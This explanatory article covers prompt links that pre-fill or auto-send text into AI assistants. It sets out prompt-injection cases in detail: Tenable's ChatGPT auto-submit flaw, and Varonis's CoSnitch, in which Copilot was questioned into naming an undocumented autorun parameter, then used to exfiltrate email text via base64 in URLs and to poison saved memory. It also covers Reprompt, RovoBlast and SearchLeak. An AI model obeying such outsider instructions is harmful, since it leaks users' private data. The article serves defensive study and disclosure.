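# Links that pre-fill or auto-send prompts in AI chat products, and how they are used to plant instructions

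## How a web link can carry a prompt

A prompt link is a web address or app link that carries text meant for an AI assistant's chat box. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot have accepted such links. Since at least 2023, people have used them for ordinary purposes such as asking a question from the browser's address bar or opening software documentation in a chat. The feature also lets a stranger put a message into someone's account. Companies have used it to plant promotional instructions in assistants, and security researchers have used it to take private data with one click.

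When a reader of a blog about office work presses a button marked "Summarise with AI", the reader's own assistant may open, already signed in, with a message in the chat box that the reader did not write. Microsoft published an example of this kind with a fictional website called productivityhub. The button was a hyperlink whose address contained the whole message, and a reader could have seen it by holding the pointer over the button. After the click, the assistant's stored memories listed the site as a trusted source.

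### The parts of a prompt link

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), an advisory from a security company, includes a harmless specimen:

`chat.openai.com/?q=What%20is%20the%20weather%20today%3F`

The host, `chat.openai.com`, is the site the browser contacts. The path comes next and identifies a page on that site. Here it is a single slash, meaning the front page; Claude's web links use `/new`, which opens a new chat. The question mark ends the path, and the query parameters follow it, each written as a name, an equals sign and a value. This link has one parameter. Its name is `q`, which search engines also use, and its value is the prompt.

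The value looks garbled because of percent-encoding. A web address cannot contain a space, and characters such as the question mark and the ampersand have special meanings in it. Whoever builds the link therefore replaces each of these with a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, which give the character's number in the standard character table. The space is number 32, or 20 in hexadecimal, so it becomes %20, and the question mark is number 63, or 3F, so it becomes %3F. Decoding the four spaces and the question mark in the specimen gives "What is the weather today?", which is the message ChatGPT receives. Anyone can decode a link this way, but a paragraph of encoded text is tedious to read in the corner of a browser window.

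Without the encoding, an ampersand in a prompt would cut the text off, because ampersands separate one parameter from the next. The site's software would treat the rest of the prompt as a new parameter.

A prompt can also be encoded twice. GitHub, the code-hosting service, offers links that open its Copilot app through an ordinary web page, and each contains a second complete link. A space in the prompt first becomes `%20`. The percent sign is then encoded as `%25`, so the space ends up as `%2520`. GitHub's sample prompt, "Investigate failing tests", becomes `Investigate%2520failing%2520tests`.

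Some parameters change the chat's settings without changing the wording of the prompt. Tenable found that a ChatGPT link could select the model and trigger a web search. GitHub's links can specify a repository (a project's store of code), a branch, and how independently the software agent should work.

App links follow the same pattern but start with a different prefix. The operating system uses the prefix to choose which program opens the link, so a `mailto:` link opens an email program and a `claude://` link opens Anthropic's desktop app. Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link* documents a `q` parameter that carries the prompt in `claude://` links. The app cuts the prompt off at roughly 14,000 characters, which is more than two thousand English words.

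For the assistants' websites, Microsoft documented these formats:

| Assistant | Address format |
|---|---|
| Copilot | `copilot.microsoft.com/?q=<prompt>` |
| ChatGPT | `chatgpt.com/?q=<prompt>` or `chat.openai.com/?q=<prompt>` |
| Claude | `claude.ai/new?q=<prompt>` |
| Perplexity | `perplexity.ai/search?q=<prompt>` |
| Grok | `grok.com/?q=<prompt>` |

The addresses on this list may not always work. In *Copilot Web App*, Jeloudev (2025) complained in November that Copilot had begun to show the query at the top of the page and leave the chat box empty. According to *Concepts*, the documentation of a plugin that adds "Open in ChatGPT" buttons to websites, Claude's web parameter broke in October 2025, and the plugin now copies the prompt to the clipboard for Claude users to paste. The documentation also lists Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral among the assistants with no documented way to fill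 the chat box from an address.

Google explains that Chrome users can send a question to the Gemini website by typing `@gemini` and the question in the address bar. A developer in the forum thread *Set prompt to aistudio via url query parameter* showed that Chrome passes the text in a request header, which is information sent with the request but not part of the address. An ordinary hyperlink cannot set such a header, so the shortcut does not give every website a way to write the question.

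### Why assistants accept prompts from links

The earliest dated uses come from people who wanted to use a chatbot like a search engine. In May 2023, angdev (2023) wrote in *iOS/Android url schemes for deep linking into the Bing AI chatbot (Bing\Edge)* that they had opened Microsoft's Bing chatbot on Android with a link that contained the question, and asked which links would do the same on Apple's iOS. In August, angdev reported that a link with a separate `sendquery` parameter worked. ChatGPT probably lacked the feature at that time. In May, before angdev's post, codekansas had updated *ChatGPT Query Detector*, a small Chrome extension that only found a `q` parameter in ChatGPT's address and entered its value in the chat bar. In an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *URL query param to open chat with initial message*, a user asked OpenAI to build this in, and a later reply reported that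 it now worked.

By July 2024, several products used this format. Hunner (2024), in *GPT and Claude from your URL bar*, tested four assistants and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity accepted a question in the address, while Gemini apparently did not. His method uses a browser feature meant for search sites. Google's *Set default search engine and site search shortcuts* explains that in Chrome, the user saves a site's search address with `%s` in place of the query, and the browser replaces `%s` with whatever the user types. This works with any assistant that reads a question from its address, and the browser's maker does not need to add support for it.

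The vendors adopted this themselves. OpenAI publishes a Chrome extension that makes ChatGPT the default search engine, and its *ChatGPT Search* explains that a search from the address bar "will automatically start a conversation". Perplexity has a similar extension with 200,000 users. Some people came to depend on these searches. One user who replied to Jeloudev's complaint about Copilot said he would keep using other assistants until the option worked again.

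Buttons on documentation pages are a second large use of these links. Programmers often want to ask an assistant about the manual page they are reading, and a button lets them do so without copying and pasting. Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, offers "Open in" options for ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok in its *Contextual menu*. ReadMe's *AI Dropdown* adds a similar menu to every guide page. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) gave selected pages of its documentation links that open a prepared Copilot prompt.

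An honest button of this kind sends a short prompt. *Page actions*, from the documentation for the free documentation template Sphinx Breeze Theme, gives the default as "Read from %s so I can ask questions about it", with the page's address in place of `%s`. The assistant then has to fetch the page. *Concepts* describes an alternative for the code editor Cursor, where the link holds the full text of the page, up to 8,000 bytes. Site owners can also change the wording, for example through a setting in Sphinx Breeze Theme, and some companies have added requests that the assistant remember and favour them.

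Teams also use prompt links to share prompts and start routine work. GitHub suggests them for sending a prepared prompt to a colleague, for launch buttons in internal documents, and for scripts and ticket systems. It warns against putting secrets in them. Anthropic suggests putting links to its programming tool Claude Code in monitoring alerts and in the written procedures engineers follow during an outage, so that whoever is on duty can open the right project with a diagnostic prompt ready. Makers of smaller products give the same reasons. *Query Parameters*, for the open-source chat program LibreChat, mentions bookmarks, launcher shortcuts and links from other apps. NanoGPT lists browser shortcuts and prompt sharing.

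A person using the search shortcut types the prompt just before pressing Enter, but someone else wrote the prompt behind a documentation button or a colleague's link, perhaps months earlier. The URL has the same form in both cases. Some products put the text in the message box and wait for the user to send it, while others send it immediately.

### What a link inherits from the user

A prompt link contains no password because it relies on the user already being signed in. When a user signs in to a website, the site stores a small identifying file, called a cookie, in the browser, which sends it back with later requests. The site accepts the cookie as proof of identity for a period called a session. If the user clicks a prompt link during that period, the chat opens in their account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search* states that users of the browser extension must be logged in, and Qlik, a data-analytics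 company, notes beside its "Open in ChatGPT" option that it "requires active session".

The same link can have different effects for different people. Anthropic's *Open the Claude mobile app with a link* describes a parameter that preselects a code repository. The app ignores this parameter unless the repository belongs to the GitHub account the user has connected, so the link alone cannot grant access to a repository.

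Saved memory is text that an assistant stores about a user and supplies to the model in later conversations. Microsoft's examples are a preferred format, the details of past projects, and standing instructions such as a request to cite sources in every summary. In an example on OpenAI's help page, a user whose saved memory records that they are vegan and live in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants "that I'd like". ChatGPT may then search for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco. A question that arrives by link in the same account can also use this memory.

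The conversation also appears in the user's chat history. One user in the forum thread *Query parameters in chatgpt* added a parameter that makes each chat temporary, so that searches from the address bar would not fill up their history.

Connectors further widen the reach of a prompt. A connector links an assistant to another account, such as email or file storage, that the assistant can read or act in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list a new connector on October 27, 2026 that lets ChatGPT find emails, check schedules and update calendar events for people who use Apple's iCloud. Once someone has set this up, a sentence in the chat box can be a request to search their private mailbox.

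The person who wrote the link does not automatically get any of this. They supply some text, and a simple click does not show them the answer. How much a hostile prompt can do depends on what the user has stored and connected. For example, OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT search while logged out, and a prompt that arrives there has no personal account to draw on.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

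Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions from someone other than the people it is meant to serve. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the problem to the model receiving all its input as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Nothing in the sequence itself distinguishes the developer's instructions from other text, so the model can end up following instructions in text it was only supposed to read.

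In direct prompt injection, the outsider's instruction is the message sent to the model. Tenable demonstrated this with a second ChatGPT link, in the same form as the one that asked about the weather. Clicking the link was enough to send the instruction in its `q` value, which was to give the same one-word reply to everything from then on and to save that rule in memory.

In indirect prompt injection, the instruction sits in material that the model reads while doing another task. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on assistants' memory, lists web pages, retrieved documents, emails and the output of software tools as possible carriers. An August 2026 report in *prompt injection*, Masnick and Moody's collection of stories on the news site Techdirt, describes a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid instructions to AI tools in court filings. Such instructions can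 be hidden in white text on a white background, which looks like a blank margin to a judge but is still read by a summarising tool. Lawyers who tested hidden text found that some models detected and reported it, while others did not.

A prompt link can deliver either form. Tenable pointed out that the text in the link may be an innocent-looking request to summarise a web page that contains the hostile instructions. A user who decoded that link by hand would find only the request for a summary.

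## Filling in a prompt and sending it

A prompt in a link reaches the model in four steps:

1. The browser loads the assistant's page, in the user's account if the user is signed in.
2. The product reads the prompt from the address and decodes it.
3. The product puts the decoded text in the chat box.
4. The user or the product sends the message to the model.

When a link pre-fills a prompt, the product puts the link's text in the chat box and waits for the user to send it, usually by pressing Enter. This review step lets the user read the prompt and either send it or close the page without sending anything.

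In auto-submission, the product sends the link's text to the model as soon as the user opens the link, with no further action needed. The prompt may still appear as a message in the conversation, but the model has already received it.

Some buttons require more steps from the user than pre-filling does. For example, the website plugin that copies a prompt to the clipboard for Claude users requires them to paste it and then send it.

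| Design | Who puts the text in the box | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying to the clipboard | User | User |
| Pre-filling | Product | User |
| Auto-submission | Product | Product |

Auto-submission does little harm when the user wrote the prompt. Someone who types a question in the address bar and presses Enter has already decided to send it, and a second Enter on the assistant's page would only slow them down. But someone who clicks a stranger's link may think it just opens a page, and that click is all it takes to send the prompt. Both links have the same form, so a product that sends every prompt in `q` also sends the stranger's.

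### ChatGPT's automatic sending

Researchers associated with Tenable found that, in April 2025, ChatGPT's website put the value of `q` in the chat box and submitted it without asking for confirmation. Tenable rated the flaw as high severity and numbered its advisory TRA-2025-22.

Tenable's November 2025 article *HackedGPT* lists this flaw among seven vulnerabilities and techniques that the company found in ChatGPT, and calls the link the simplest of its prompt injection methods. The user only had to click the link once. For the other methods, the user had to ask ChatGPT to summarise a page that contained a hostile instruction, or ask a question that led ChatGPT to such a page in its search results.

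The link also gave the prompt a more direct route to the user's data. Tenable concluded from its experiments that ChatGPT used a second model, SearchGPT, to open web pages, and that SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories. An instruction hidden in a web page therefore reached SearchGPT first, and the researchers needed another technique to pass it to ChatGPT. A prompt in `q` went straight to ChatGPT, which did have access to the memories.

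The `model` and `searchHint` parameters, which set the model and trigger a web search, also helped attackers. An attacker could test a prompt on several models and make the link select the one that followed it most reliably, whatever model the user normally chose. `searchHint` probably helped with links that only asked for a summary of a hostile page.

The repair took almost three months. Tenable reported the flaw to OpenAI on 15 April 2025 and wrote again on 21 April. OpenAI released a fix to 1% of users on 22 April and told Tenable on 30 April that all users had it. On 6 May Tenable noticed that the problem persisted, and OpenAI asked for more information that day. On 8 May OpenAI asked for ideas on how to fix the flaw, and Tenable supplied some.

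Tenable asked for an update on 18 May and 4 June. On 7 June OpenAI was still working on a fix. On 29 June Tenable gave notice that it would publish in two weeks, and on 10 July it reminded OpenAI that the date was 14 July. OpenAI answered on 11 July, 87 days after the first report. It had improved a check called `safe_url` and added protections against automatic sending. The new protections rely on Sec-Fetch-Site, a header the browser sends to indicate whether a request came from the same site, another site, or no site.

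The two changes affect different stages of an attack. The link check, which *HackedGPT* calls `url_safe`, examines most web addresses in ChatGPT's answers before the user sees them and removes those it classes as unsafe. It can limit what a hostile prompt does after ChatGPT receives it, but Tenable later found a way around it. Only the header-based protection affects whether ChatGPT sends the prompt. It could also let OpenAI keep automatic sending for searches from the address bar, which its own Chrome extension offers, while stopping it for links on other websites.

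Tenable did not publish what the first fix changed or why it failed. Its advisory lists the July changes as the solution, but its timeline ends with OpenAI's answer and includes no new test. The November article leaves some doubt about whether the July changes worked, because it describes the automatic sending in the present tense. It also reports that Tenable had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws and that several attacks still worked on GPT-5, then the latest model. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* likewise reported a partial repair. Neither article says whether the link flaw was among those fixed. The GPT-5 demonstrations that Tenable illustrated began with a blog comment or a search result, not a prompt link, so the present tense probably describes the flaw as Tenable first found it.

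### CoSnitch and the undocumented parameter

Copilot had a separate link parameter for automatic sending. *CoSnitch* (2026), a report by the data-security company Varonis, describes three flaws in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. According to the report, a link with only the `q` parameter filled the chat box, and the user still had to press Enter. If the link also contained `autorun=1`, Copilot sent the prompt as soon as the page loaded. Microsoft had not documented the `autorun` parameter.

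The researchers learned about the parameter from Copilot. They first asked how to run a prompt without any action by the user, and Copilot answered that prompts do not run on their own. It gave a technical reason with each refusal, and the researchers asked about that reason next. Their questions covered the structure of Copilot's addresses, deep links (links that open a particular place in an app), and pages that load with text already in the box. While explaining why automatic sending would not work, Copilot named the parameter, described what it used to do, and listed the protections that supposedly disabled it. The researchers built the link from this description, and Copilot ran the prompt.

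PC Gamer's *Copilot was bamboozled into revealing how to hack itself, security researchers claim* reports that, according to Copilot, the parameter "supposedly no longer worked." A chatbot's description of its own software is weak evidence because models can invent technical details. Copilot was right about the parameter but wrong about the protections, and the researchers could only find this out by trying the link.

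Varonis calls the method meta-hacking and argues that it applies to any AI agent with a chat interface. One success with one product is weak evidence for that claim. Varonis also did not explain how Copilot got the information. If it came from public text, an attacker could have found the parameter without questioning Copilot. Microsoft credits Lior Adar of Varonis, Spandan Pokhrel, and Anshuman Goel of Microsoft in its security advisory, so Varonis may not have been alone in finding the flaw.

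#### What the prompt could read

An attacker could deliver the link by email, in a chat message or as a QR code. When the victim opened it, Copilot loaded in the victim's signed-in session and treated the prompt as a request from the victim. Varonis found that the prompt ran to completion even if the victim closed the tab as soon as the page loaded.

The prompt's reach depended on the victim's Copilot connectors, which could include Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive. In the tests, Copilot retrieved the full text of emails, including one with a password in plain text. Varonis also gives examples of prompts that request calendar entries with attendees' names, files with revealing names, recent Copilot chats and the contents of saved memory. Gmail's protections were working as intended, because the user had given Copilot permission to read the mailbox. The weakness was that Copilot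 treated every request in the session as the user's own.

The second flaw allowed exfiltration, the transfer of private data to a place the attacker controls. Copilot can open web pages to summarise them. The researchers' prompt made Copilot add the stolen text to the address of a page on their server and then open that page. Web servers normally record the addresses that visitors request, so the text ended up in the researchers' log. On the network, the request looked like any other that Copilot makes when it opens a page.

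For larger amounts of data, the researchers had Copilot convert the text to base64, a code that represents any data with a small set of letters, digits and symbols. Base64 makes text about a third longer, since it turns every three bytes into four characters, although Varonis wrote that it compresses the data. It is useful to an attacker because the encoded text can go in a web address and filters looking for passwords may not recognise it.

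#### What the attack could store

The third flaw let an attacker add text to a user's saved memory without a prompt link. In the demonstration, a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page in which the researchers had hidden an instruction. Copilot read the instruction along with the article, saved the attacker's text to the user's memory and returned a normal-looking summary. Getting an outsider's instruction or false fact written into saved memory is called memory poisoning. In one of Varonis's examples, the user's Copilot later described a known software vulnerability as posing no risk.

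The stored instruction remains active in every new conversation until the user deletes it in Copilot's memory settings, although Varonis calls it permanent. The usual steps after an account break-in, such as changing the password, ending all sessions and registering the device again, do not remove it. A prompt that Copilot sent automatically could also write to memory, so an attacker with a working link did not have to wait for the victim to request a summary.

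#### The report, the patch and the score

Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. Techzine's *Copilot reveals how it got hacked*, which relies on reporting by Ars Technica, dates the report to November and names the product as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. Varonis is the better authority on the date because it made the report. It is probably also right that the product was the free consumer version, since Kantra (2026), in *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*, identifies the same version and Microsoft's advisory lists it as "Copilot Web".

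Microsoft entered the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. That score counts as high on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, where the critical range starts at 9.0. Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own separate scale.

The score reflects an attack that works over the internet, is not complex and needs no existing access to the victim's account. Microsoft also recorded that the attack needs an action by the user. Varonis describes it as needing no click, meaning none after the page has loaded, but the victim still has to open the link. A second score of 7.7 takes into account that an official fix existed and that Microsoft classed working attack code as unproven.

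Neither company found evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real victims. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. The advisory has a single entry, for information disclosure, and does not list the memory flaw separately. Varonis presents the August patches as covering all of CoSnitch.

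### When Copilot's `q` stopped sending

Varonis has published two different descriptions of what `q` did. In Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), a January post about an earlier one-click attack on Copilot Personal, `q` alone was enough to submit a prompt. Copilot processed a link with `q=Hello` exactly as if the user had typed "Hello" and pressed Enter. In the August post on CoSnitch, `q` alone only filled the box.

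The dates of the research probably explain the difference. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot vulnerability allowed attackers to quietly steal your personal data* (2026) dates Varonis's report of Reprompt to August 2025 and Microsoft's patch to 13 January 2026. Varonis reported CoSnitch between the two, in December 2025. If `q` had still sent prompts automatically in December, the researchers would not have needed a second parameter, and they would have had little reason to ask Copilot how to send a prompt automatically, since they had already reported a way in August.

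Most likely, then, Microsoft stopped `q` from sending prompts automatically at some point between August and December 2025, and the January post describes Copilot as Varonis had found it the previous summer. Jeloudev's November 2025 complaint about the empty chat box offers some support for this, since it suggests Microsoft was changing the feature that autumn.

Other explanations are possible. Companies often release a change to some users first, as OpenAI did with its first fix, so two people may have seen Copilot treat the same link differently in the same week. The remark about `q` in the August post could also come from a test that Varonis made after its original report. The January patch may then have stopped the automatic sending. Microsoft's advisory does not give the parameter's history, and the exact date of the change is unknown.

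In February 2026, Microsoft made another change, which according to Techzine stopped `q` from inserting text into the input field. That would have ended pre-filling as well. More extensive fixes followed in August. If Techzine's account is right, the description of `q` in Varonis's August post was already out of date when Varonis published it.

| Date | What Copilot did with `q` | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
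| By August 2025 | Sent the prompt on opening | Varonis, with the date from Windows Central |
| November 2025 | Showed the query but left the box empty, for at least one user | Jeloudev's complaint |
| By December 2025, probably | Filled the box, and sent the prompt only if `autorun=1` was present | Varonis |
| February 2026 | Stopped inserting the text directly into the box | Techzine |
| 18 August 2026 | Stopped sending prompts through `autorun=1` | Varonis and Microsoft |

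It is unclear whether the February change already blocked CoSnitch. If `autorun` could only send text that was in the chat box, it would have had nothing to send once the box was left empty. But the software may have taken the prompt directly from the address, in which case the attack would have worked until August. Kantra calls the August release a "final fix", which is consistent with a repair in stages but doesn't prove that the February change left the attack working. The flaw therefore stayed open for somewhere between about two and about eight months after Varonis's report.

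### Why a restriction on `q` can fail

If Microsoft did restrict `q` in the autumn of 2025, links could still send prompts automatically by including `autorun=1`, a parameter that few people outside the company knew about. Someone who tested Copilot with an ordinary prompt link would have seen the text waiting in the box, and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Copilot no longer sent prompts from links.

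Microsoft has not explained why the parameter still worked. Someone may have forgotten it, or the protections that Copilot described may have existed and failed. A company may also keep an old parameter because removing it would break an unknown number of prompt links that people have saved in bookmarks, browser shortcuts and scripts. Microsoft's chat products have had more than one such parameter. In 2023, angdev got a link to the Bing chatbot to work with `sendquery`, whose name suggests a similar purpose to `autorun`, though no published evidence connects the two.

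A product can avoid the problem by running the check at the point where a message is sent. If the software doesn't send text from a link until the user presses a key or a button on the page, it doesn't matter which parameter triggered the send. If the check covers only `q`, the developers have to find every other parameter that can send a message, including those their predecessors added. In its January post, Varonis recommended that companies treat all text from links as untrusted and apply safety controls from the moment it arrives until the assistant has finished acting on it. CoSnitch, which Varonis had already reported to Microsoft by then, shows why checking the text only on arrival is not enough.

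Users cannot make up for a missing check by reading more carefully. Varonis advises them to read a pre-filled prompt before it runs, which is sensible if the link waits for them to send it, but a CoSnitch link sent its prompt immediately. Past experience with Copilot would not have helped, because a link could either fill the box and wait or send its prompt at once. Users could recognize a link that sent its prompt by the `autorun=1` after the encoded prompt in the address, but only if they looked before clicking and knew what the parameter did.

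## Who is the author of a prompt that arrives in a link

As Rijo describes it, a chat product builds the model's input from a system message with the developer's instructions, the user and assistant messages so far, the output of tools, and any web pages or emails it has fetched. The product treats anything sent from the chat box as the user's own words. It therefore puts the text of a prompt link in the user's message, with nothing in the input to show that an outsider wrote it.

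The position matters because developers train models to give some messages more weight than others. In April 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy that ranks the developer's rules first, the user's requests second, and text from third parties below both. Rijo calls this ranking "a preference, not a partition", because a model does not always follow it. With a prompt link, the ranking can fail to protect the user even when the model follows it perfectly, because the stranger's sentence is ranked as the user's own request.

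A stricter remedy, a perfect boundary between instructions and data, wouldn't help either, because the product puts the link's text with the instructions. Programmers used such a boundary to stop SQL injection, the attack that prompt injection is named after, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They sent commands and data to the database separately. No one has built an equivalent for language models.

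### Parameter-to-prompt injection

In its January 2026 post on Copilot, Varonis used the name "parameter-to-prompt injection" for prompt injection in which a value in a web address becomes the assistant's instruction. The technique is older than the name, and Varonis credits Tenable's work on ChatGPT and research on Perplexity by LayerX, a browser-security company.

The parameter can have any name. In Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), a report on Atlassian's workplace assistant Rovo, it was `rovoChatPrompt`. The term also covers any purpose, from a practical joke to theft, because it only describes how the text reaches the assistant. The term fits less well when a link changes a setting. LayerX found that an unrecognised value in another of Perplexity's parameters made the assistant use its memory instead of searching the web. The outsider chose that value too, but it contained no written instruction.

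### Five cases

Security guides usually divide prompt injection into direct and indirect, but they define the two differently. Some go by where the hostile text appears, in the message or in material the model reads, and others by who types it. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man calls an injection direct when the attacker types the instructions into the chat field. An earlier edition of OWASP's *LLM01*, the prompt injection entry in a widely used list of risks, similarly attributed direct injection to "a malicious user".

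When a user copies a prompt from a friend's message and pastes it into the chat box, the user knows who wrote it and has chosen to use it, much as a manager signs a letter that an assistant drafted. If the prompt is hostile, it counts as direct injection because it appears in the user's message, even though the attacker never typed anything into the product. Microsoft classes this route as social engineering and warns that copied prompts may contain hidden instructions about memory.

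A pre-filled prompt that the user sends unread produces the same message. Here the product put the text in the input box, and the user may not realise that someone else wrote it. The user decided to press Enter but made no decision about the content.

With an auto-sent prompt, the user only decided to open a page. The model can receive exactly the same characters as in the two previous cases, so no one can distinguish the three by wording alone.

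The link that Tenable described only asks for a summary of a hostile page. This is indirect injection by either test, even if the user has read and approved the request. Unlike in ordinary indirect injection, the attacker supplied the request as well as the page, so they didn't have to wait for someone to ask about the page.

The last case is a search string that the assistant treats as a command. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw, which Microsoft has since fixed, that made the search page of the business version of Copilot follow instructions in a field meant for search queries. Treating the query as something to look up suggests indirect injection, while treating it as the user's input to the product suggests direct injection.

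| Case | Who put the text in place | Who sent it | Where the hostile text was | Type, judged by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt copied from a friend | User | User | User's message | Direct |
| Pre-filled prompt sent unread | Product | User | User's message | Direct |
| Auto-sent prompt | Product | Product | User's message | Direct |
| Request to summarise a hostile page | Product | User or product | Fetched page | Indirect |
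| Search string followed as a command | Product | Product | Search query | Unclear |

Judging authorship by where the text appears in the conversation gives the first three cases the same label, although the user's part in them ranges from informed choice to none. If authorship depends on who typed the text, the user is the author in none of them. The three cases differ in whether the user agreed to the content, which neither test takes into account.

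MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has a finer classification in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which divides *LLM Prompt Injection* into three subtypes. *Direct* applies when the attacker injects prompts "as a user of the LLM", but the person who writes a prompt link is not the user. *Indirect* requires a "separate data channel", such as a database or website, but the link's text arrives through the user's channel. An auto-sent prompt probably fits *Triggered* best, in which a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off the injection. Clicking a link is such an action, though MITRE's description seems to be mainly about AI agents.

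When Microsoft classified promotional "Summarise with AI" buttons, it used the general code for prompt injection rather than choosing one of the three subtypes. It also added codes for a user opening a malicious link and for memory poisoning. Together, these codes describe the event better than any of the subtypes does.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, published a new edition of its list of LLM risks in August 2026. According to Invicti (2026), a security company, the prompt injection entry now also covers instructions that persist in memory and the wider damage possible with AI agents. Prompt injection kept first place, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded incidents. The ranking is based mainly on a vote among practitioners, so it is better evidence of what they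 worry about than of how often attacks happen.

### What separating user and outside text can do

Microsoft lists "content separation" among Copilot's safeguards and describes it as distinguishing the user's instructions from external content. This suits a hostile web page, because the product fetches the page itself and can mark the text as external before the model reads it.

Sorting text by the channel it came through works less well for prompt links. Microsoft presents its safeguards as protection against cross-prompt injection, its term for instructions embedded in documents, emails and web pages. It lists links separately among the routes to memory poisoning. If Copilot sorts text by channel, it treats text from a link as the user's, but Microsoft does not explain how Copilot classifies such text.

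Of the five cases, separation helps most with the request to summarise a hostile page. It could also help with the search string, if the product passes the string to the model as something to look up. It can't help much with a prompt copied from a friend, because the product usually has no record of where pasted text came from.

When a page loads a prompt from a link, the software has a record that the text came from the address, and it could label the text accordingly. It is harder to decide what the model should do with labelled text. If the model never acted on it, a link asking about the weather would get no answer. The product would need to give the text an intermediate level of authority, so that the assistant answers a question from a link but asks the user before changing memory or searching a mailbox. Labelling every value in the address's `q` parameter would also label questions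 that users type in the address bar themselves. And if a user rewrites half of a pre-filled prompt, the result is written partly by the user and partly by whoever made the link.

Microsoft also filters prompts for known injection patterns. A filter can catch hostile wording regardless of who wrote it, but blocking every request to remember something would also block the ordinary requests that users write themselves.

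### The comparison with cross-site request forgery

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In cross-site request forgery, one site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is signed in. MDN's guide *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* gives the example of a bank. A user signs in, and the bank's cookie stays in the browser. The user then visits the attacker's page, which contains a hidden form asking the bank to transfer 1,000 to the attacker. A script submits the form as the page loads. If the browser attaches the cookie, the bank makes the transfer.

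GCVE's *Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF)* entry gives the standard definition, in which a site does not or cannot sufficiently verify that the user intended a request. Auto-submission fits this definition well because the cookie identifies the user's account but is not evidence that the user chose the words.

MDN lists three conditions for an attack: the request changes something on the server, the site relies only on cookies to recognise the user, and the attacker can predict every parameter. An auto-sent prompt can meet all three, because it starts a conversation and may alter memory, the site identifies the user by their session, and the format of the link is often public. Rovo's address had a field for the organisation's identifier, which an outsider might not know, but Varonis found that if a link left it empty, Atlassian would send the user to their default organisation.

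#### Opening an address should not change anything

Browsers fetch web pages with GET requests. HTTP, the protocol that governs these requests, classes GET as "safe", which means that the visitor asks only to read something and expects no change on the server. The server may still log the visit or charge an advertiser for it, since the visitor did not request that. But a site with an address such as `page?do=delete` must not delete anything just because someone opened that address.

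The rule protects users from software as well as attackers, because search engines and browsers also open addresses automatically. *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (Willison, 2005) discusses a Google program that loaded links in advance to speed up browsing. It did this inside password-protected applications, where it could trigger every "delete this" link and bypass the confirmation boxes developers had added.

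Pre-filling follows the rule, since the prompt has no effect until the user sends it. Auto-submission defeats the rule's purpose but may comply with its wording, because the browser typically fetches the assistant's page with a GET request, and a script on the page then sends the prompt in a second request of another type.

That second request also gets past some of the usual defences. A site can block requests from a forged form on another site by putting an unpredictable token in its own pages and refusing any request that lacks it. But the script that sends the link's prompt runs on the assistant's own page, where the token is available. A site can also restrict when browsers send its cookies with requests from other sites. The Lax setting still allows the cookie to accompany an ordinary clicked link. The Strict setting does not, but the script's request comes from the assistant's own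 page, so it can include the cookie anyway.

A product therefore has to check, when the page loads, where the link came from. MDN recommends the Sec-Fetch-Site header as a defence against request forgery, and OpenAI used the same header in its protections against automatic sending.

#### Where the comparison fails

A bank can list the requests that move money and protect each one. An assistant may have a single request for sending a message, and the effect of that request depends on the message's wording, the model and the user's connectors, so developers cannot list the dangerous prompts in advance.

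Banks also have little reason to accept transfers that begin on other websites, while assistants accept prompt links so that other websites can use them. If a product refused every prompt from another site, prompt buttons on documentation pages would stop working.

The comparison with request forgery does not cover a pre-filled prompt that the user sends without reading. The signed-in user pressed Enter on the assistant's real page, so the request passes every technical test of whether the user intended to send it. Request-forgery defences can show that the user meant to send a message, but not that the user knew what it contained.

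### Product flaw or user error

In August 2025, LayerX reported that a crafted link could make Perplexity's Comet browser leak data from a user's email and calendar. Perplexity at first replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". CyberInsider counts two reports, one on prompt injection and one on exfiltration, and says Perplexity marked both this way.

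One can argue that a harmful prompt link does not prove that the AI product is defective, just as a fraudulent email does not prove that the email program is. The parameter exists to carry prompts, the user chose to open the link, and the assistant used only the access the user had granted. But the user granted that access for their own requests. If a link lets a stranger use it, the product has failed to separate the stranger's requests from the user's.

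Other vendors have acted as though the researchers were right. OpenAI changed ChatGPT after Tenable's report, Atlassian fixed Rovo and published the flaw through the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, and Microsoft fixed Copilot. They may still disagree about severity. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, while the flaw's general severity score was 6.5 out of 10, or medium. All these prompts ran automatically, so the cases are weak evidence of how vendors would treat a link that only fills in the prompt and leaves the user to send it.

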